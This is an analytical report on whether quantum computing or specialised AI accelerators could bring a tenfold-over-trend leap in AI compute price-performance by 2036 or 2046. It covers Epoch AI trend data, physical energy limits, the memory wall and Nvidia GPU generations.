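# Will quantum computers or specialised AI chips bring another leap in AI compute within 10 to 20 years?

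## What counts as a compute leap, and the present trend

In AI, "compute" means the arithmetic computers do to train a model and then run it. The amount used for the largest models has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, and more compute has fairly regularly produced better models. Some technologists expect a further jump within 10 to 20 years from quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of very small physical systems, or from chips more specialised for AI than today's.

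Popular forecasts often use the outdated phrase "specialised graphics chips" to mean AI accelerators, which are any chips that people design or use mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. The phrase comes from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first made for drawing video games and became the main hardware for AI because it does many arithmetic operations at once. AI accelerators include GPUs as well as narrower designs such as Google's TPU, which has nothing to do with graphics.

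### The forecast in its strongest form

Pat Gelsinger, a former Intel chief executive who now invests in hardware start-ups at Playground Global, predicts a leap from both quantum computers and specialised chips. Zuhair's *“Quantum Computing Will Pop the AI Bubble,” Claims Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger* quotes a *Financial Times* interview in which he expected quantum computing to go mainstream in two years and GPUs to start being displaced by the end of the decade. In More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger* (2026), he argues that inference, which is running a model after it has been trained, has to become 10,000 times better, and that chips combining computing with memory could bring gains of 1,000 or 10,000 times. He also says that Snowcap, a start-up that builds logic circuits from superconductors, might eventually make AI data centres 1,000 times more energy efficient. He expects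 quantum computers to tackle problems that would take any other computer a billion years.

Gelsinger has spent 45 years in the industry, but his figure of 10,000 is a target. He says he calculated it from the energy, computing and cost of web search, so it reflects what he thinks the market needs rather than what a particular circuit can do. His firm has also invested in Snowcap and the quantum company PsiQuantum. In the 2026 interview he describes conventional, AI and quantum machines as a "trinity" that divides the work, which is a milder claim than saying GPUs will be displaced.

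The most carefully argued case for quantum computing in AI is *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), by Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. They are among the technology's most committed advocates. They argue that information always resides in matter, so physics determines which operations a computer can perform, and the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set that physics allows. They also point to a proposed quantum algorithm that could train certain neural networks in far fewer steps, but it needs a quantum memory that they call "aspirational" at present. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old. The field dates from the 1950s, so that deadline falls in the 2050s, beyond the 20-year window.

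Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, makes the boldest forecast for accelerators. Nenni's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Predicts ‘Hyper Moore’s Law’ Pace for AI* quotes his hope that the company could "double or triple performance every year at scale" for ten years. He is much more cautious about quantum computers, which he expects to take two decades to go mainstream, according to the *Financial Times*. *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site, says that conventional computing is running into limits of speed, energy and scale, but reports that experts expect no widespread commercial use of quantum machine learning within the next decade.

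### Neural networks, GPUs and number formats

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, which form a table, or matrix. Processing one example means multiplying this matrix by a list of inputs, or vector, which takes a million multiplications and about a million additions. If the computer handles 1,000 examples together, the inputs form a matrix too, and the layer becomes one matrix multiplication of about two billion operations. Nearly all of the arithmetic in a large language model has this form.

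Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip performs per second. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for each word fragment of training text. Two of these are for the forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and four are for working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take about 475 years to train it, and 10,000 such GPUs would take about 17 days.

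The work can be divided this way because each entry of the resulting matrix depends on one row and one column, not on any other entry. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has a small number of powerful cores that are good at following a program with many branches. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers, which suits matrices but little else. Gelsinger, who spent his career on CPUs, told More Than Moore that a basic if-then-else step is "a terrible thing to do" on a GPU.

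Chips also differ in how many bits they use for each number. Scientific programs traditionally use 64 bits, while AI has moved from 32 to 16 to 8 and sometimes 4. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, but four bits can represent only 16. Multipliers for shorter numbers take much less silicon and energy, so the same chip can hold more of them. Memory can also deliver more numbers per second when each one is shorter. A FLOP/s figure is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the number of bits, because a manufacturer can quadruple the figure by quoting 4-bit operations where it used to quote 16-bit ones.

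### Qubits, gates and error correction

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, which is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of both values in which each has a numerical weight called an amplitude. The squared size of an amplitude gives the probability of measuring that value. Two qubits have four amplitudes and *n* qubits have 2ⁿ, so describing 50 qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers. A quantum gate is an elementary operation, usually on one or two qubits, that changes the amplitudes in a fixed way. A quantum program is a sequence of gates with a measurement at the end.

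Measuring 50 qubits yields only 50 ordinary bits and destroys the superposition. A similar limit applies to putting data in, and Spiropulu and Neven note that this constraint has led most people to expect early quantum computers to suit problems that involve small data and big calculations. A quantum algorithm helps only where someone has found a sequence of gates that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

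Physical qubits, the hardware units, also make frequent errors. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals disturb them, and a good gate between two of them fails roughly once in a thousand operations, while a useful calculation may need billions of gates. Engineers can protect ordinary bits by keeping three copies of each and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong one time in 1,000, the vote is wrong about three times in a million. An unknown qubit state cannot be copied, so physicists instead spread the state of one logical qubit across many physical qubits and repeatedly measure joint properties of neighbours, such as whether two of them agree. These checks reveal errors without revealing the stored state. A conventional computer then infers from the pattern which errors probably occurred and corrects for them.

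If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, each increase in the size of the code lowers the logical error rate by a further factor. But larger codes need more physical qubits. In the surface code, the most studied scheme, a square patch of width *d* takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, which is 97 at width 7 and 1,249 at width 25. A machine with 1,000 physical qubits may therefore be too small for even one high-quality logical qubit. A quantum computer is called fault-tolerant if its error correction works well enough for long calculations.

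### Ten times over trend

A compute leap is at least a tenfold gain over the existing trend in price-performance or energy efficiency on real AI work. Price-performance is peak operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on chips. Energy efficiency is operations per joule of electricity.

A compute leap means much more compute per dollar or joule, so buying more of the same chips does not count. A company that buys ten times as many GPUs gets ten times the compute for ten times the money, and it can keep growing this way only while it has enough money and electricity. Forecasts about quantum computers and new accelerators concern this efficiency, so a test of them has to hold spending constant.

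The words "on real AI work" also matter because a device can be much faster at one operation without making the whole job much faster. Huang explains this in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* with Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If computation takes half of the total time, a chip that computes a million times faster makes the whole job only about twice as fast. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 90% of the running time and a new device does it 100 times faster. The job now takes 10% plus 0.9% of the old time, a speed-up of about nine. The device would miss a threshold of ten even though the claim of 100 times was true, and even before accounting for improvements in GPUs in the meantime.

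### The present trend

The most useful public source for a baseline is *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of the inputs to AI from the research institute Epoch AI. According to its November 2026 version, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and the cost of training by a factor of 3.5 a year. The price-performance of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The dashboard has no comparable growth rate for energy efficiency.

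Spending grows 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, which together would raise training compute about 5.2 times a year, close to the observed 5. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to compare their contributions is on a logarithmic scale, where they add. Training compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year, and better chips account for 0.17 powers of ten, or about a quarter of the growth. Higher spending accounts for the rest by paying for more chips and longer runs. This split is rough because the figures cover different periods.

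Spending cannot keep supplying three quarters of the growth in training compute. If it kept growing 3.5 times a year for ten years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 trillion, close to the yearly output of the United States. If spending levelled off, better chips alone would need four years to provide the growth that the field now gets in one. A leap in hardware would therefore matter more in the 2030s than it would today, and it should not have to beat the current growth of 5 times a year to count as one.

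The 1.49 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars, across 24 kinds of chip. The series has only 12 quarters, from early 2023 to the end of 2025, and the 90% confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. However, Epoch also estimates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years. Two chips from one company are weak evidence, but they make it less likely that the short series covers an unusual period.

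Epoch's measure multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers scores no higher. Epoch counts chips that Google and Amazon procure for their own use at close to cost, but Nvidia's at prices that include its large profit margin, so a lower price does not necessarily mean a better chip.

Claims about hardware progress over a decade differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch's figure is a 37-fold gain per dollar, while NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* claims a 1,000-fold gain for inference on a single GPU, with a factor of 16 from simpler number formats. In 2023 Huang told investors that his company had made the processing of language models a million times faster in ten years. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than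 ChatGPT*, he credited new algorithms and larger systems as well as chips, and it was unclear how the gain would be measured. By March 2026, according to the trade publication Capacity, he was claiming 40 million times more compute in ten years for a system of five rack-sized computers. These figures could all be correct, but only Epoch's measures compute per dollar, and a forecast that starts from one of the others will show a leap that did not happen.

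### What the trend gives by 2036 and 2046

Compounding Epoch's rate gives the baseline. The last row of the table is that baseline times ten, the level at which a leap begins.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Gain after 10 years (2036) | Gain after 20 years (2046) |
|---|---|---|
| 36%, low end of the interval | 22 times | 470 times |
| 49%, central estimate | 54 times | 2,900 times |
| 66%, high end of the interval | 159 times | 25,000 times |
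| Threshold for a leap | 540 times | 29,000 times |

A forecast of "50 times more compute for the money by 2036" is slightly below the current trend of 49% growth a year. Inventors naturally compare devices still in the laboratory with the GPU on sale today, so many of their claims are less impressive when measured against the trend. A tenfold improvement is less than six years of progress at the current rate. A chip with 100 times today's price-performance that reached the market in 2036 would be less than twice as good as the trend.

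If Gelsinger is right about a 1,000-fold gain and it arrives as price-performance by 2036, it would be 19 times the trend and clearly a leap. If it arrives in 2046, it would fall short of the trend, and even a 10,000-fold gain would be only 3.4 times the trend. Huang's hope of doubling or tripling every year would mean a gain of 1,024 times or 59,049 times over a decade. Either would count as a leap if it were performance per dollar. But he said "at scale", which could include larger systems with more chips, and part of the gain would then come from higher spending.

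In the 20-year column, the high end is almost nine times the centre, so an error in measuring today's trend could be mistaken for most of a leap by 2046. A forecaster should therefore write down the threshold now as a fixed number, 540 or 29,000 times the price-performance of 2026.

### The move to GPUs around 2012

People who expect another jump often point to the last one, when researchers moved deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from CPUs to GPUs. Nvidia had already made GPUs programmable for other purposes. Huang told the Lex Fridman Podcast that its engineers first made the part of the chip that colours pixels programmable, then gave it standard 32-bit arithmetic so that scientists could bring over their existing software. In *AI Will Drive Scientific Breakthroughs, NVIDIA CEO Says at SC24*, Huang dates the start of CUDA, a system for writing general programs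 for GPUs, to 2006. Nvidia put CUDA on every GeForce gaming card. By Huang's account, this raised the cost of the cards by half when the company's gross margin was 35%, and its market value fell from perhaps $7 billion to about $1.5 billion. He did it to build a large installed base, because programmers write for machines that many people already own.

Neural networks turned out to suit GPUs. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU, and cut one job from several weeks to about a day. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in under a week. It won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had switched to this approach. Google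 had used a cluster of 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion weights. In 2013 Coates and colleagues, in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems*, trained one of that size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs.

Whether this passes the tenfold test depends on the comparison. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), engineers at Intel, which sells CPUs, tuned 14 demanding programs for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. Their programs were not neural networks, and their CPU was newer and had four cores, but they were right that tuning matters. Some of the 70-fold gain came from software that did not make full use of the CPU. Researchers at the time did get the larger gain in practice, because that was the software they had, but the gain from the hardware alone was smaller and may have been less than tenfold.

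Moving AI training from CPUs to GPUs was a departure from trend. GPUs had been improving steadily for years to serve video games, but the move caused a jump in the price-performance available for training. Such a move happens once, and afterwards progress continues at the pace of the new hardware. The much longer boom that followed came from developers spending more, because the results now seemed worth the money. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, and chips did not improve nearly that fast.

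Moving to GPUs was also easy, for reasons a new technology cannot count on. Sales to gamers had already paid for the factories and large-scale production, a student could buy the card in a shop, and the algorithms hardly had to change. Even so, six years passed between CUDA and AlexNet, and Huang says Nvidia's bet took a decade to justify. On that timetable, a new chip or quantum computer would have to be on sale and open to ordinary programmers by about 2030 to transform AI by 2036.

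## How much further ordinary AI chips can improve

A baseline of 49% a year until 2046 holds only if ordinary chips can keep improving that fast. Engineers have sped up AI chips in several ways, some of which work only once. To check this assumption, a forecaster can split the past gain into its sources, see which ones are nearly used up, and measure how far today's chips are from the limits of physics.

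### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Nvidia claims that a single GPU's peak speed at running neural networks rose 1,000-fold in ten years. The best-known breakdown of that gain is in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends his comparison to the B200, a 2024 chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Peak speed rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years, from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 20,000 trillion.

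| Source of the gain | Ten years to the H100 | Twelve years to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do a whole matrix operation | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | none | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

On a logarithmic scale, using shorter numbers accounted for 41% of the 12-year performance gain, matrix instructions for 30%, and smaller transistors for 13%. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times, so the newer chip draws about four times as much power.

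Epoch AI's hardware data provide a check because they allow comparisons within a single number format. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, with further gains from new formats and from tensor cores, Nvidia's name for its matrix units. Removing the factors for number formats and sparsity from Dally's breakdown leaves a gain of 75 times, or 43% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed grew faster, doubling every 1.43 years, or 62% a year. They count tensor cores together with the ordinary arithmetic units and cover only Nvidia's data-centre chips. They also conclude that "Huang's law", the popular name for Nvidia's claimed pace, is nearly twice the real rate because it mixes number formats.

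Dally's total therefore looks reasonable for what it measures, but his split is rough. Without shorter numbers and matrix instructions, it leaves a gain of only six times in 12 years, from smaller transistors and the second piece of silicon. Yet the ordinary 32-bit units, which benefit from neither, went from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 130 trillion in Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, according to the company's specifications. That is a gain of 33 times in 14 years. Dally measured the effect of smaller transistors by performance per watt, so his factor of three leaves out whatever Nvidia gained by letting the chips draw more power.

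### Sources that run out

Shorter numbers save so much energy because a multiplication circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible before a number has a single bit, and they could cut the energy of multiplication by at most 16 times, if models still worked with such short numbers. The saving for a whole chip would be smaller because it also uses energy to move data.

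Nvidia needed two techniques to make 4-bit numbers accurate enough. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explains that most weights in a network lie near zero and a few are much larger. If the 16 values available with four bits covered the whole range, most of them would go to the few outliers. Nvidia treats the outliers as if they were smaller, which packs the values more closely where most of the weights are and makes four bits nearly as accurate as six. It also gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor. This adds half a bit per number, so Nvidia's "4-bit" format takes 4.5 bits per number.

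Dally thinks designers can represent numbers with "quite a bit less than four bits" and that chip speed could double several more times. One idea is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. The worst-case error is 9%, against 13% for a comparable conventional format. But he also says that the easy steps are over and that anything after four bits will be harder.

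Further improvements to matrix instructions would save little energy. In the older manufacturing process in Dally's comparison, fetching and decoding one instruction with its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single multiply-and-add. A tensor core does 128 operations with one instruction, which cut this overhead to 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic. On the GPUs that Nvidia sells today it is about 11%, so removing it completely would save only a tenth of the energy.

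Sparsity doubles the peak speed if two of every four weights are zero, and otherwise gives no speedup. Developers have to remove weights to fit that pattern and then retrain the model. Future chips could skip a larger share of zeros, though irregular patterns are hard for hardware to exploit. Dally worked on the problem for four or five years before finding that a fixed pattern worked.

The last factor in the table comes from using more silicon. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the machines that print circuits limit its area. The H100 has one die close to that limit, while the B200 joins two in one GPU. Dally said of this step, "We kind of cheated a little bit." Joining the dies shortens the distance between them and speeds up communication, but it also takes twice the silicon, so it does little to improve performance per dollar.

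Only smaller transistors have delivered gains generation after generation, and those gains have slowed. The names of manufacturing processes went from "28 nanometres" to "4 nanometres", which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but Dally says the spacing of the wires shrank slightly less than threefold. His factor of three over 12 years is about 10% a year. Extending a trend of 40% or 50% a year therefore means assuming that engineers will find new sources of improvement as large as the ones they have just used.

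### Why shrinking no longer saves as much power

A transistor is an electrical switch. To change its state, a circuit charges or discharges a small capacitance *C* at a voltage *V*, which turns about ½*CV*² of energy into heat each time. Lowering the voltage saves the most energy because the heat depends on the square of the voltage.

For decades, each new generation of chips had smaller transistors that ran at lower voltages. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described the consequences in 1974. If every length and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their old values, capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the square of the voltage falls to 0.49. The energy per switch is proportional to the product of these two, so it falls to 0.34. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. A chip of the same size therefore does almost three times as much work while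 producing about the same heat (0.34 × 2 × 1.4 ≈ 1).

This stopped in the 2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, the leak grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the voltage that holds it off. Chips have therefore stayed near 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink multiplies the heat from each square millimetre by 0.7 × 2 × 1.4, or about 2. Designers responded by holding clock speeds nearly level and adding more units that work in parallel, which is one reason GPUs overtook CPUs for this kind of work.

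Wires are a second obstacle. Shrinking a transistor reduces its capacitance, but a millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance whatever its width. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) found that the standard value of 2 picofarads per centimetre did not change between 2007 and 2022. (CMOS is the kind of circuit in nearly all digital chips.) At 0.7 volts, changing one bit on a millimetre of wire therefore takes about 0.05 picojoules. The paper lists about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip and 5 for fetching one bit from external memory. Sending a 16-bit number across the chip thus takes about 64 times as much energy as the arithmetic, and fetching it from external memory more than 500 times as much.

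Even without wires, computing with ordinary logic would require a minimum amount of energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived from thermodynamics. A gate with two inputs and one output erases information, because the inputs can't always be worked out from the output. Erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A gate in a modern chip uses at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 35,000 times as much. Engineers could not get all the way down to the limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping a bit stored with so little energy. Reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times the limit.

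### An estimate of the limit

Ho and colleagues combined these effects into a formula for the least energy that one 4-bit operation could take:

energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

The first term is for transistors, where *Q* is the heat from one switch and *N* is the number of switches per operation. The second term is for wires, where *C* is now the capacitance per metre, *L* is the length of wire per transistor and *V* is the voltage. The formula assumes that each switch charges one wire.

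The main uncertainty is in *N*. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in a typical operation, so *N* could be as low as 30. Control circuits and other overhead could raise it to 3,000. The other ranges are 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for *Q*, a tenth of today's value up to today's value for wire capacitance, 12.5 to 190 nanometres for wire length, and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for voltage.

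Taking the middle of every range on a logarithmic scale gives 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors. The wires use about the same amount, so the total would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, with a standard deviation of a factor of about five in either direction. Their estimate is lower because in many draws either the transistor energy or the wire energy is large, and that alone determines the result.

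The H100 does an estimated 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The estimated limit is for 4-bit operations, so it was divided by 16 for comparison, since a 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times the work of a 4-bit one. This leaves room for a 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency, with progress equally likely to stop before or after that point. The estimate assumes that designers keep nearly all wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit, which is optimistic for a chip that also has to fetch data from memory. It excludes reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information, as well as analogue chips and chips that compute inside their memory.

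Published figures for whole systems show how much of this room the chips of 2026 have used. NVIDIA gives the peak speed of a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Dally's slides describe a server with eight H100s that draws 11.3 kilowatts. Dividing speed by power gives operations per joule, leaving out the extra speed from sparsity:

| Number format | Estimated limit | H100 server | Rubin site | Room left |
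|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180 times |
| 8 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 170 times |
| 4 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | no 4-bit units | 14 × 10¹² | 340 times |

Over roughly four years, efficiency rose by a factor of 2.3 at 16 bits (23% a year) and about five at 8 bits (49% a year). Most of the room for improvement remains. The Rubin figures may be somewhat high, because Nvidia multiplies the number of GPUs by their peak speed, but the power management that fits so many into 100 megawatts may run them below that speed.

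Engineers can achieve some of the remaining improvement with known methods. Nvidia's researchers built a small experimental accelerator that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts when half its inputs are zero, about seven times the Rubin site's figure. But its clock speed is only 152 megahertz at low voltage, compared with 1,760 at high voltage, so matching the speed of the high setting would take almost 12 times as many units. Lower voltage therefore saves electricity but requires more silicon, and buyers today spend far more on chips than on electricity.

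### How long the room lasts

If efficiency grows by a fraction *g* each year, a margin of *M* lasts ln *M* / ln(1 + *g*) years. The 40% annual growth rate for leading accelerators comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that rate, a hundredfold margin lasts ln 100 / ln 1.4, or about 14 years. The table shows how long different margins last. Its first and last rows are roughly one standard deviation below and above a margin of 200.

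| Margin left | 20% a year | 40% a year | 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 20 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | 14 years | 10 years |
| 200 times | 29 years | 16 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times | 38 years | 21 years | 15 years |

Raising the margin tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, delays the limit by only seven years if chips improve by 40% a year. Slower improvement, at 20% a year, delays it by 11 years even with a margin of 100. Progress would probably slow well before the limit, so the table gives the latest dates at which each rate could still hold.

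Physical limits alone are unlikely to end the 40% annual trend by 2036, since ten years of it would raise energy efficiency 29-fold. Twenty years would raise it 837-fold, which is more than the central estimate of the remaining room for improvement allows. A leap to ten times the trend would require about 290 times today's efficiency by 2036 and 8,400 times by 2046. The first figure would use up all the remaining room and the second far exceeds it, so ordinary digital chips are very unlikely to provide such a leap.

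Dally himself is more modest and expects about a tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient models. He gave no dates, but a tenfold hardware gain would sustain the trend for less than seven years.

Energy use eventually limits price-performance too. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost of computation would fall only 11-fold. If they also became 207 times more efficient, it would fall about 2,300-fold, which is less than the baseline's 2,900-fold gain by 2046. The comparison is inexact because Epoch's trend leaves out electricity, but buyers have to pay for electricity as well as chips. By the 2040s, cheaper manufacturing could not keep the cost of computation on trend unless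 electricity also became much cheaper.

### The memory wall

These figures measure only arithmetic, but a chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can work on them. Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the memory wall. It matters most when a language model writes, because the model produces one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses, and for a single user it uses each weight in only one multiplication and one addition.

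If a model uses 100 billion weights for every token, stored in Nvidia's 4.5-bit format, the weights fill 56 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 trillion bytes a second, so reading them once takes 2.9 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 340 tokens a second. The 200 billion operations needed for each token would take only 0.006 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ a second. The chip therefore spends 99.8% of the time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic would make almost no difference to its speed.

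Comparing operations per byte gives the same result. Rubin can do about 1,800 operations for each byte it reads, but this job needs only 3.6. Serving about 500 users together would close that gap, because the chip could read each weight once and use it for all of them. However, the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, and large groups slow down the answer for everyone. Training has less of this problem because it processes many tokens at once.

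Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At the rates they found, bandwidth grows about eightfold in a decade, while the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic grows almost 130-fold. Peak figures are therefore becoming a worse guide to real speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* cites an estimate that common supercomputing work uses only 5% to 20% of peak performance.

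Chip makers have started to put more effort into memory. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first measure includes memory and the links between chips. Both also grow when more chips are sold, so neither tracks price-performance, but the difference suggests that peak arithmetic now understates progress in running agents. Dally says Nvidia's Blackwell systems reach about 250 tokens a second for each user, and the company is aiming for 2,500 to 5,000.

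### Blackwell, Rubin and their successor

Forecasters often exaggerate progress between GPU generations by comparing peak figures at different precisions, or by treating a chip with two dies as the same amount of hardware as a chip with one. In the table, a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second, and "dense" means the figure excludes the doubling for sparsity.

| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
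|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Dense 4-bit petaFLOP/s | none | 10 | 35 |
| Dense 8-bit petaFLOP/s per die | 2 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes a second | 3.4 | 8 | 19.2 |

Nvidia's Rubin chip delivers 17.5 petaFLOP/s in dense 8-bit calculations, nearly nine times the H100's 2. Rubin has two dies to the H100's one, so the gain per die is 4.4 times, which is still a large improvement for four years. Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin, 25 times the H100's figure, but according to its notes that number is for sparse calculations. It also uses a lower-precision format that the H100 lacks. The dense figure in that format is 35 petaFLOP/s.

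Blackwell looks weaker than Rubin on this test. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at dense 8-bit arithmetic, but most of that gain came from using two dies instead of one, and each die is only 25% faster. The rest of the advertised increase came from the new 4-bit format. Memory bandwidth more than doubled, which helped with generating text even where arithmetic speed per die had barely changed.

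Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's performance when the two are compared with the same number of dies and in the same format, which is a smaller gain than headlines suggested. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported five times the performance, comparing 50 petaFLOP/s with 10. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes the 50 as a sparse figure, while the 10 matches Blackwell's dense figure. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, Rubin has about 62% more transistors than Blackwell's later GB300 version. NVIDIA also doubled the amount of data each tensor core handles per clock cycle.

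Part of the gain came from cutting back on other kinds of arithmetic. Rubin's dense 16-bit speed is four times the H100's, but only twice as high per die. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists Rubin at 0.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 8-bit whole numbers, an eighth of the H100's speed. Designers can make this trade only as long as chips still have less useful functions to remove.

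Nvidia also claims that Rubin runs models at a tenth of Blackwell's cost per token and trains them with a quarter of the GPUs. The training claim roughly fits a 3.5-fold gain in arithmetic speed. The tenfold saving is harder to explain because memory bandwidth rose only 2.4-fold, so most of the saving would have to come from software, faster links between chips and the choice of task. Nvidia tested one model with long inputs at high speed for each user, and it says the performance figures may change. Forecasters should wait for independent measurements before assuming a tenfold saving per generation.

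Rubin Ultra, the announced successor to Rubin, mainly adds more silicon. Wccftech reported that the original plan was for four dies, a terabyte of memory and 100 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits. Rubin's advertised figure is 50 petaFLOP/s from two dies, so performance per die would stay the same.

### A 2022 forecast of when GPUs would stall

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast the end of GPU progress. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the progress. They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and each core needed a minimum number of transistors.

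The forecast's median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. It predicted that GPU performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second. It did not account for tensor cores or for stacking circuits on top of each other.

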